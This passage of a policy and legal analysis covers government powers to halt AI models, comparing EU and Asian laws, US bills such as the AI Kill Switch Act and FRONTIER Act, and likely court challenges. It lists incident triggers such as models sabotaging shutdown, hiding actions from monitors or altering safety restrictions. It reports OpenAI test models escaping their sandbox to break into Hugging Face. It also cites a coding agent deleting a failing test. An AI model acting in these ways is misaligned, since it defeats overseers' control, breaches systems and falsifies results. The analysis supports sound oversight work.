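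Perez's discussion of article 93, in a version dated 4 October 2026, mentions no use of it. This is weak evidence that the Commission did not use the article in its first two months. A case could also have started without outsiders noticing, because the early steps need not be public.

Article 93 covers a model's presence on the European market. National authorities have separate powers over products built on such models, and can order a company to withdraw or recall a risky product within a maximum of 15 working days. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring, must also have a "stop" button or something similar. Perez points out that no public authority can press that button. It is for the people who oversee the system on behalf of the organisation using it.

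### Korea, Vietnam and China

The Asian laws differ mainly in who can order a stop and what has to happen first.

| Law | Who can order a stop | When |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | To prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | The Minister of Science and ICT | After an investigation finds a breach of the Act |
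| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | The responsible state agency | After a serious incident, when necessary |
| China, generative AI measures of 2023 | The relevant regulators | If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious |
| China, human-like AI measures of 2026 | The relevant regulators | If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious |

Korea's older law comes closest to an emergency halt power. An agency head can ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown", and they must comply unless they have good cause to refuse. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole central government and no office is responsible for it. The law also does not require companies to build a shutdown function, although the science minister may recommend one. Korea's newer AI law,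 in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation, which makes it too slow for an emergency.

Vietnam's law, in force since 1 March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets the state order them to do so. A transitional clause lets the state act earlier against systems that were already running when the law took effect. During a grace period of 12 to 18 months, the state can have one of these systems suspended if it poses a risk of serious harm, even before any incident.

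The Chinese rules mostly concern the content a service gives people. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it. Since July 2026, providers of AI that behaves like a human companion have also had to limit or stop the service when they discover a major security threat, and keep the records. If a company refuses to correct a violation, regulators can close the service. Fines are very small by European standards, at no more than 200,000 yuan even when people have been harmed.

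### How rare are these powers?

Perez surveyed forty documents that govern AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea, Vietnam and internationally. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything: the EU AI Act, the five Asian laws in the table and one California law. Of these requirements, only Article 93(1)(c) of the EU AI Act applies to a general-purpose model itself.

He counted a provision if it lets someone order an AI system or service interrupted, or requires someone to carry out or enable an interruption. An order to end a violation also counted if obeying it might mean taking the system down, which is how Korea's newer law qualified. He left out measures against a single user, such as closing an account, and rules that only require app stores to remove an app. He also excluded laws about older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that ban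 a particular output, such as deepfakes. The seven include enacted provisions that were not yet in force.

Halt powers are more common than "seven of forty" suggests. Twelve of the forty are international agreements, technical standards or companies' own commitments, most of which could not bind anyone. Another 13 are American state laws on companion chatbots, which Perez counts separately although they address much the same problem. That leaves 15 national and regional instruments, seven of which have a binding stop requirement. The other eight include Executive Order 14409's voluntary scheme and the White House accord.

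The American halt power is narrow. California's AI Transparency Act requires a company that licenses out its AI system to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. The customer must then stop using the system, but it stays available to everyone else.

Perez also read the companies' own policies, which are mostly about delaying or withholding models. Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two of the three competitive situations its policy describes. OpenAI would halt further development of a model with critical capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind would withhold a model whose remaining risks were unacceptable. None of the three policies specifies when the company would shut down a model already in use. Developers that sign the EU's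 voluntary code of practice do promise to withdraw or recall a model if its risks are unacceptable, but they make that judgement themselves.

Perez looked only at instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, so his forty do not include the export-control law that Commerce used in June. Governments have many such general laws, on trade, product safety or national security, and could probably use some of them to stop a model too.

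## Halt powers in the bills before Congress

In June, the Commerce Department used a law written for exports to stop Anthropic's models. Several proposals would give officials a halt power written for AI. Two of them, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, reached the House on 23 July 2026, and their full texts are published. The others include a bill that would pause advanced AI development, a draft by Anthropic, and a draft that senators were still negotiating in September. The proposals differ most on whether officials must wait for something to go wrong before using the power, and on whether it covers unreleased models.

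### The AI Kill Switch Act

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, the secretary of homeland security decides, acting through the department's cyber defence agency, CISA. The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but does not need their agreement. The secretary can issue an order after determining that one of four kinds of incident has occurred:

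- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

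The fourth kind is very broad. The bill gives examples, such as a model altering its own safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights without permission, but the list is not exhaustive, and an incident can qualify without causing harm. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. The main restraint is that any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

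The order can require the company to cut off a single account, end all user access or shut the model down. When the department writes its rules, the bill requires it to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving essential work to an earlier version. Anadolu Agency notes that the company would carry out the order itself, because the bill gives officials no direct access to its servers. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then verify, with a visit if necessary.

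The bill covers a broad list of incidents, but it is no use against a danger that has not yet produced one. For example, Amazon's researchers found a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards that a person could exploit, but it was probably not a covered incident. Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, cited the cyber capabilities of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as evidence that the law had fallen behind, yet his bill would probably not have let anyone halt either model.

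The revenue test could miss new models too. A company qualifies only if it offers the technology to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means a single model, OpenAI could not qualify through GPT-5.6, which it released in the summer of 2026, before 2027. If it means expensive AI systems in general, OpenAI almost certainly qualified already. The department could settle this when it updates the definitions of covered companies and systems, which the bill requires every year. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would also decide which incidents count, but the bill's rulemaking clause does not mention incidents.

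An order has no end date. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request counts as refused if the secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

The bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026). Eight days earlier, House Democrats had elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post. The post should help him more in the new Congress than in December, when Republicans still decide what reaches the floor.

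### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is a much longer bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It grew out of their nearly 300-page draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Most of the bill concerns transparency reports and outside audits. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, describes it as "still a visibility bill at heart" but says it now has strong enforcement powers.

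Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk much as the three state laws do, with the same thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The risk must also be present or impending.

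The section can apply before anyone is hurt. It covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, even one with no customers or revenue.

Commerce can act in two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lapses after 45 days at most. Commerce must normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but it can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to wait. A final order needs a written finding that states its factual basis. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time.

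A company can shorten the first stage by requesting a hearing quickly. Commerce must decide within 30 days of the request, and the provisional order lapses seven days after that decision. If the company requests the hearing on the day it receives the order, the order can last at most 37 days, unless Commerce issues a final order before it lapses.

Three clauses deal with problems that came up in June or under the War Powers Resolution:

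- Every order must state the criteria for lifting it, and Commerce must answer a request to lift it within 14 days. Anthropic had no published criteria to meet.
- An order automatically covers fine-tuned versions of the model, and later models trained largely on its outputs, unless it provides otherwise. A developer could not escape by releasing an update under a new name.
- Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Actions outside it would be unenforceable.

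The third clause applies only when the official's stated reason is an imminent catastrophic risk, so Commerce could still use export controls by citing a lesser danger or foreign access. An official with a weak case might prefer that route because it avoids the written finding and the deadlines.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by 18 November. Trahan is now rewriting it. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on incident reporting, audits and risk disclosure, but the revision she summarized on 19 November would let stricter state laws survive. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group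 CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that she had not released the full text, so the emergency power could still change.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of homeland security | Secretary of commerce |
| Required finding | A listed incident has occurred | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Amount of harm | 10 deaths or $100 million, or none for some behaviour | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
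| Length of an order | No limit | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| Review | The secretary, then the D.C. appeals court | A Commerce hearing, then the D.C. district court after a final order |
| Maximum penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations |
| Notice to Congress | A report, with no deadline | A copy of the order within three days |

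Both bills target companies. An agency that runs a model for its own use earns no revenue from it, so the Kill Switch Act would not cover the agency. The FRONTIER Act excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so Commerce could not base an order on the Pentagon's lawful use of a model.

### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

In September, Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the bill would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests.

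The bill would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps. This power would give officials evidence before an emergency, which section 8 of the FRONTIER Act alone does not.

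The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. Democrats take control of the Senate's agenda from Thune and Cruz on 3 January, so a deal reached after that would depend much more on Klobuchar's party.

Anthropic has sent members of Congress its own draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes as an early, private version. Commerce could halt a model's release or use only by asking a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model. The government would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk, on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A chemical or nuclear danger would apparently not qualify.

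Anthropic has an interest in that design, since under it Commerce would have needed to persuade a judge before taking Anthropic's models offline in June. The idea may still be good, but legislators should expect a company to draft a halt power that officials will find hard to use.

### Pausing first

According to Crowell & Moring, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress has set up a federal agency to protect the public. Bernie Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate in September, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in the House.

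The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, access secured systems without authorisation, and keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. Existing models can do the first two to some extent. The ban could therefore cover products now on sale if meeting any one criterion were enough, but it would be much narrower if a system had to meet them all.

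The pause has the same default as the lapse rule for deployments, which keeps a model off unless Congress acts. It would protect the public from a danger nobody had recognised in time, but would also stop many projects that pose no danger. A filibuster against creating the agency could prolong the pause for years.

House members were planning more bills in November. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the Sanders–Casar bill, intends to propose a Human Control Over AI Act, which would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards were in place. Company employees who deployed unauthorised systems or disabled safeguards could face criminal charges. Lieu is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, and Broadband Breakfast reports that he would reject any bill that stopped states from going further than the federal rules.

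### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to Anadolu Agency, two models escaped the test environment's restrictions and got into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced one still in internal testing. Hugging Face announced the intrusion in mid-July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, two days before the House bills appeared.

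Even if each proposal had already been law and officials had learned on 21 July whose models were responsible, no order could have prevented the intrusion, which was over by then. An order could only have stopped OpenAI from running similar tests, or from using or releasing the models.

**The AI Kill Switch Act** would probably have been the hardest to use, although its sponsors introduced it days after the disclosure. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Homeland Security could point out that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. OpenAI would reply that "other structured testing" has no such condition. The exemption has a sensible purpose, because developers need to provoke bad behaviour to study it and would test less if each successful test risked a shutdown.

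OpenAI could also argue that the agents were pursuing the goal it had given them. Homeland Security could fairly answer that the bill's examples of lost control include altering safety restrictions without authorisation. The unreleased model raises another problem, because a company must make the technology available to outsiders to be covered. An order against GPT-5.6 Sol would have been possible on a generous reading of the bill, but an order against the unreleased model would have been very doubtful. The secretary can change the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule, but not the definition of an incident, which contains the testing exemption.

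**The FRONTIER Act** would have applied to both models, assuming each took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Section 8 covers development and internal use, and a test is part of one or the other. It would have been harder to show that the danger was large enough, because breaking into one platform did nothing close to $1 billion in damage. Commerce would have had to argue that models able to escape once might next attack a hospital network or a power company.

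That argument looks good enough for a provisional order on 21 July. Commerce could have written it narrowly, for example by banning tests of hacking ability on either model until OpenAI had shown that its test environment was properly isolated. GPT-5.6 could have stayed on sale. The order would have run like this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | Commerce serves the provisional order |
| 24 July | Deadline for sending congressional committees a copy |
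| 31 July | Last day for OpenAI to request a hearing |
| 30 August | Deadline for a decision, if OpenAI asked on the last day |
| 4 September | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 30 November | A final order issued on 1 September lapses, unless Commerce renews it |

A final order would have been harder to justify. OpenAI said publicly in July that it was strengthening the protections around its tests. If those improvements worked, Commerce would have had to lift the order.

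OpenAI would also have had to report to Commerce within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had lost control of a model. Unlike the state laws, the bill counts loss of control as a critical safety incident even when nobody is hurt. Hugging Face could have reported through the same confidential channel, because the bill opens it to the public.

The Senate draft, as reported, would let the government block a release. That power could later have kept the more advanced model from reaching customers, but it would not have stopped a test.

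Anthropic's draft would have required Commerce to convince a judge that there was a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or a threat to more than 50 people. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading labs has caused damage on that scale. To order a halt, the judge would have had to rule on what the models might do next, and an internal test would have had to count as "use".

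**The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** might have prevented the intrusion, since its pause covers development. If the pause had applied to OpenAI's work, OpenAI would have had no advanced model to test, and a halt order would have been unnecessary.

| Proposal | Could the government have halted anything? | From when | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Doubtful | 21 July | GPT-5.6 Sol |
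| FRONTIER Act | Probably, at least provisionally | 21 July | Tests and internal use of both models |
| Senate draft | Not the tests | Before the next release | Release of the more advanced model |
| Anthropic's draft | Only if a judge agreed | After a ruling | Release or use of either model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No order needed | Before the test | Advanced development generally |

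Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, responded to the incident by seeking to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act. He wanted a committee to take up the bill in September. A containment rule would suit this kind of accident better than a halt order, because the rule would apply before the test starts.

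### Department, board or court

A department can act fastest, and it already has staff who follow the technology. Commerce houses CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and Homeland Security has CISA, the cybersecurity agency. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the centrist think tank Third Way, calls direct government regulation straightforward because the roles are familiar. It describes CAISI as an obvious choice to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

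But halt powers depend on the government's capacity to test models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI under which developers could release a model if the centre missed its deadline. It warns that such a requirement is only as effective as the centre's staffing allows. Emergency orders would have a similar weakness, since officials who cannot test a model quickly must rely on its developer or a competitor, as they did in June when Amazon brought them the evidence.

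Political favouritism is a more serious worry. The President can fire a cabinet secretary at will, so an administration could halt the models of a company it disliked while sparing a friendlier one. Commerce also promotes American business, which could make it slow to act. Homeland Security has less reason to protect the industry's sales, but also less experience evaluating models.

Before *Trump v. Slaughter*, an independent board would have been the natural choice to decide whether to halt a model. Members with fixed terms from both parties could have built up expertise and resisted pressure from the White House. Now the President could almost certainly fire the members of any board with the power to halt a company's model. None of the five proposals gives the decision to a board whose members are protected from removal. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, has called for an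 independent AI safety agency, but if the agency could order halts, Congress could not stop the President from firing its leaders.

A court is much better protected, because the President cannot fire a judge. The government would have to show evidence before the halt rather than defend itself afterwards. Going to court need not add much delay, because federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side. In June, officials took nearly a day to issue the order against Anthropic, and they could plausibly have asked a judge in that time.

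Judges would struggle more with the substance. They would have to weigh classified and highly technical claims in an afternoon, and they tend to defer to the government on national security. A court also cannot act until the department asks it to, so although it can block an unjustified halt, it cannot order a necessary one that the department never requests.

The best arrangement is probably a department order that expires within a few days unless a judge extends it. Officials could then stop a model immediately, and an order without good evidence would not last long. The FRONTIER Act does nearly the reverse. It bars courts from reviewing a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until Commerce issues a final one.

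### Standards as well as emergencies

Safety groups want binding government standards that apply before anything goes wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) argues that letting companies define safety for themselves amounts to having no standards. The group wants a federal regulator to set minimum rules that can only become stricter, and to examine each major developer from the outset. Emergency halts would be a backup for threats that develop faster than the rules, and a court would promptly review them.

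Its president, Brad Carson, nevertheless called the AI Kill Switch Act a "commonsense safeguard", and the Alliance for Secure AI praised it. The bill requires companies to be able to shut their models down, but its published standards for doing so would be voluntary.

The FRONTIER Act goes further: Commerce would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and the largest companies would have to hire licensed private verifiers to judge whether their precautions were adequate. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary.

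Americans for Responsible Innovation would rather have the government do this checking at first. Its *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* points out that no independent market for it exists yet, and insists that officials keep their authority to act even after one develops. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that with only about five frontier labs, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. This is a good point, though a private company with five possible clients might pay its assessors far better than CAISI does.

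Standards would make emergency orders easier to defend. If a company had broken a published rule on isolating its tests, Commerce could cite the violation instead of having to predict a billion-dollar attack.

### Competition with China

The White House and Republican leaders have long argued that heavy regulation would give China the lead in AI. Ted Cruz argued at a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the United States would beat China by innovating faster rather than by copying European regulation. Trump's July 2025 action plan was titled *Winning the Race*. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted by Broadband Breakfast.

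This objection is strongest against the Sanders–Casar pause, which would hold back American developers while Chinese ones continued. A long halt could do similar but smaller harm, particularly if it removed a tool for defending against cyberattacks, as the June order did with Mythos 5.

The objection that a halt would hurt the United States in its AI race with China is weak against a short order covering one dangerous model. A few weeks' delay would probably not decide a race that has lasted years, and an American model that attacked American companies would not help the country win. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a developer also has no exception for foreign companies operating in American commerce, so a Chinese firm serving American customers could receive an order too, although enforcing it might be difficult.

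Much of the argument has been about state laws. In November 2025 Trump warned that China would catch up if American companies had to obey fifty sets of rules. A single federal halt power would not create that problem, and Cruz was later willing to negotiate over one. The industry may care more about whether stricter state laws survive. Matt Schruers, head of the tech trade group CCIA, has warned that an overly restrictive approach that isn't calibrated for risk might invite legal challenges.

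### What Congress would hear and could do

The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act would both require the government to tell Congress about an order. Homeland Security's report would have to name the company and explain the determination and the actions ordered, but the department could legally send it months later.

The FRONTIER Act would require Commerce to send a halt order to the House and Senate commerce and judiciary committees within three days of issuing it. If that rule had covered the June order against Anthropic, the committees would have had a copy by Monday 15 June. Commerce would also have to notify the committees within seven days of an order ending, and report on its use of the power every six months.

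Neither bill lets Congress end an order, and the accounts of the other proposals describe no such power. Congress would have to pass a law to end one, perhaps a spending rider barring the department from using any money to enforce the order.

For Democrats in 2027, an administration that refuses to issue orders may be the bigger problem. No committee can make the secretary act, and the FRONTIER Act would require notice to Congress only after the secretary issues an order. If a verifier warned Commerce of an imminent catastrophic risk and the secretary did nothing, the bill would not require anyone to tell Congress. An amendment could fix that by requiring that the committees receive a copy of each warning when Commerce does.

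## How a company could challenge a halt order

No American court appears to have ruled on an order taking a frontier model offline. Commerce lifted its June order against Anthropic a week after the first lawsuit over it, so no judge had to decide. A company that challenged a later order would have to rely on cases about newspapers, coal mines and spoiled poultry. It could make four main arguments for lifting the order, and a fifth, a claim for lost property, that could only win compensation.

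### Whether a model's output is speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, so the company would first have to show that halting a model restricts somebody's speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as the company's own expression. An AI company could say the same about the choices it makes in training. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to follow a written constitution of principles and values, as the D.C. Circuit noted in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

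The majority in *Moody* did not decide how to treat algorithms that only respond to what users do, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether a company is still expressing itself once it leaves the choices to an AI tool. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage of the case. But she let the company assert its users' own right to receive information. That argument may be safer because it doesn't require a court to identify a speaker.

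The company could also argue that the model is speech because it is software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning fits a model's weights poorly, since they are billions of numbers that nobody reads. Even if code counts as speech, the government can regulate what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function.

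The outcome would probably depend most on the government's reason for the halt. If an agent has been breaking into servers, the government can argue that it is stopping conduct rather than speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises, even though the closure also stopped book sales. An order based on a model's answers about pathogens would be more vulnerable, because officials would be objecting to content. They would normally have to show a compelling interest and that no narrower measure would protect it. They might manage that for weapons, since *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) upheld a ban on teaching even lawful skills to terrorist groups. They would almost certainly lose if they halted a model for its political opinions.

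The TikTok ruling helps the government less than one might expect, because the Court assumed without deciding that the law restricted speech.

### A hold before release

An order that stops speech in advance is a prior restraint, and courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the government could not justify stopping newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled 15 days after a judge first ordered the *Times* to stop, which is less than the 19 days Fable 5 was offline.

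*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, adds procedural rules for when a government requires people to get permission before speaking. The censor had to approve a film quickly or go to court, any hold before a ruling had to be brief, and the censor had to prove that a ban was justified.

The closest case to a model release is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program, and export rules required him to get a licence first. An appeals court panel called the licensing scheme a prior restraint and faulted it for lacking firm deadlines and proper court review. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government then loosened its rules, and the case ended without a final ruling on the question. *Bernstein* therefore helps predict what a company would argue, but it gives little indication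 of whether the company would win.

The government would reply that a model is a product and that drugs and aircraft also need approval before sale. It could add that weapons secrets are different from other speech. In 1979, a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, although the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

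These precedents seem most useful to a developer that wants to publish its weights or a research paper. A company selling access to a model on its own servers looks more like a business offering a service, so a court could well treat a hold on it as ordinary safety regulation, though no court has decided either case.

### When officials can act first

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking someone's liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice and a hearing beforehand. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the private interest, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and the burden on the government of adding more procedures. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterwards.

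The classic example is *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908). City health officials demanded that a warehouse company hand over 47 barrels of poultry they said was rotten, and the company refused. A city ordinance let officials seize and destroy unfit food without a hearing. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance because waiting for a hearing could make people ill, and because the owner could later sue for damages and make the officials prove that the food was bad.

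Mining law gives the government similar powers but requires more procedure. Under the federal mine safety law, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must order miners out of the affected area and describe the danger in writing. The surface-mining law also allows emergency orders, which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). The Court accepted that inspectors would sometimes be wrong, but found it sufficient that the law set specific criteria for an order and provided prompt review afterward.

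The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second of two crashes that killed 346 people in total. The day before, the FAA had said it had no basis for a grounding. It changed its position after satellite data and evidence from the crash site in Ethiopia suggested that the two flights had gone wrong in similar ways. The grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing had recommended it, which helps explain why it never became a major court case.

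| Order | Finding required | Who makes it | How soon review follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food seizure in Chicago | The food is unfit to eat | City health officials | After the seizure, when the owner sues |
| Mine withdrawal | A danger could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury before someone can fix it | A federal mine inspector | The operator has 30 days to apply to an independent commission, which must offer a hearing promptly |
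| Surface-mining stoppage | Imminent danger to the public, or significant imminent environmental harm | An Interior Department inspector | A decision on temporary relief within five days of a request; a hearing within 30 days, or the order lapses |
| 737 MAX grounding | An air-safety emergency requires immediate action | The head of the FAA | The FAA must begin a proceeding immediately; the company has 60 days to petition an appeals court |

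A halt order is easier to defend than the Chicago seizure in one way, because officials can restore a model but not a destroyed barrel of chicken. But the evidence would usually be weaker. An inspector can smell bad meat or measure methane, and the FAA had two crashes to compare. Officials who halt a model before it has hurt anyone would rely on test results that the developer may dispute, so a mistake is more likely and a quick hearing is more valuable.

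In the Chicago case, the court also assumed that an owner could get damages for a mistake. A company today would struggle to get them, because the law that allows negligence suits against the federal government excludes claims over officials' policy judgements. That is a good argument for giving the company its hearing sooner.

### Payment for a halted model

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property it takes. A regulation that only limits how an owner uses property can count as a taking if it goes too far. Under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), courts look at the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action.

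An AI company could show a large loss, since a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and may be out of date within a year. But in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, and a halt of a few weeks is far shorter. A court would probably also consider what the company could still sell. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders who could no longer sell eagle feathers received no compensation, partly because they could still own and exhibit them.

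For an ordinary halt order, a takings claim looks like the company's weakest argument. It would be much stronger if officials seized a copy of the weights and ran it themselves. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court required payment when the government took raisins from farmers, and it has long treated trade secrets as property too.

### Legal authority and evidence

The company's best argument may be that the official had no power to issue the order, or no good evidence for it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts set aside agency actions that exceed the agency's legal authority or are "arbitrary" and "capricious". Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to the agency's reading. Courts also judge an action on the reasons the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers can't add new ones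 in court.

Raul (2026), in *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*, calls the governance of frontier AI the "epitome" of a major question, meaning one so important that officials need clear permission from Congress to decide it. He signed a brief supporting Anthropic, but a court could easily reach the same conclusion about a halt order based on a law written for something else.

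The government can reply that judges usually defer to its predictions about national security, which often depend on secret information. It can also point to statutes that block this kind of review. For example, the export-control law behind the June order exempts decisions made under it from the usual review under the Administrative Procedure Act. That would have left a company with constitutional claims and the argument that officials had acted entirely outside their powers, an argument the Supreme Court compared in 2025 to a "Hail Mary pass" in football.

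### Laws that single out a company

The Constitution bars Congress from passing a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the salaries of three named officials whom a congressman had accused of subversion. A company could challenge a law that named its model on the same ground.

To win under the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial, the company would have to show that it was punished as well as named. In *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the D.C. Circuit upheld a law that barred federal agencies from using one Russian company's antivirus software, because Congress was trying to protect government networks rather than punish anyone. Companies have occasionally won. In 2002, another federal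 appeals court struck down a New York law that made one electricity company absorb the costs of a nuclear plant's shutdown. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the ban protects corporations.

The argument that a halt order is a bill of attainder would probably fail against an order from a cabinet secretary, because such an order is not a law passed by a legislature. Anthropic made the argument anyway in its suit over the Pentagon's designation, according to Raul. The August ruling in that case has no section on attainder.

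### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Late in 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two statutes. Designations under each statute have to be challenged in a different court, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

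**The California case** went to Judge Rita Lin, who blocked the government's actions within a month and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticising it. The official justification was a four-page memo that the Pentagon wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. Days before the designation, Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the company might sabotage it.

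Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. The main risk cited in the memo was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic could have explained, if asked, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Lin relied partly on *Hesai Technology*, an August decision in which the D.C. Circuit required the government to show a company the unclassified evidence against it before labelling it a Chinese military company, unless there was a specific need to act quickly.

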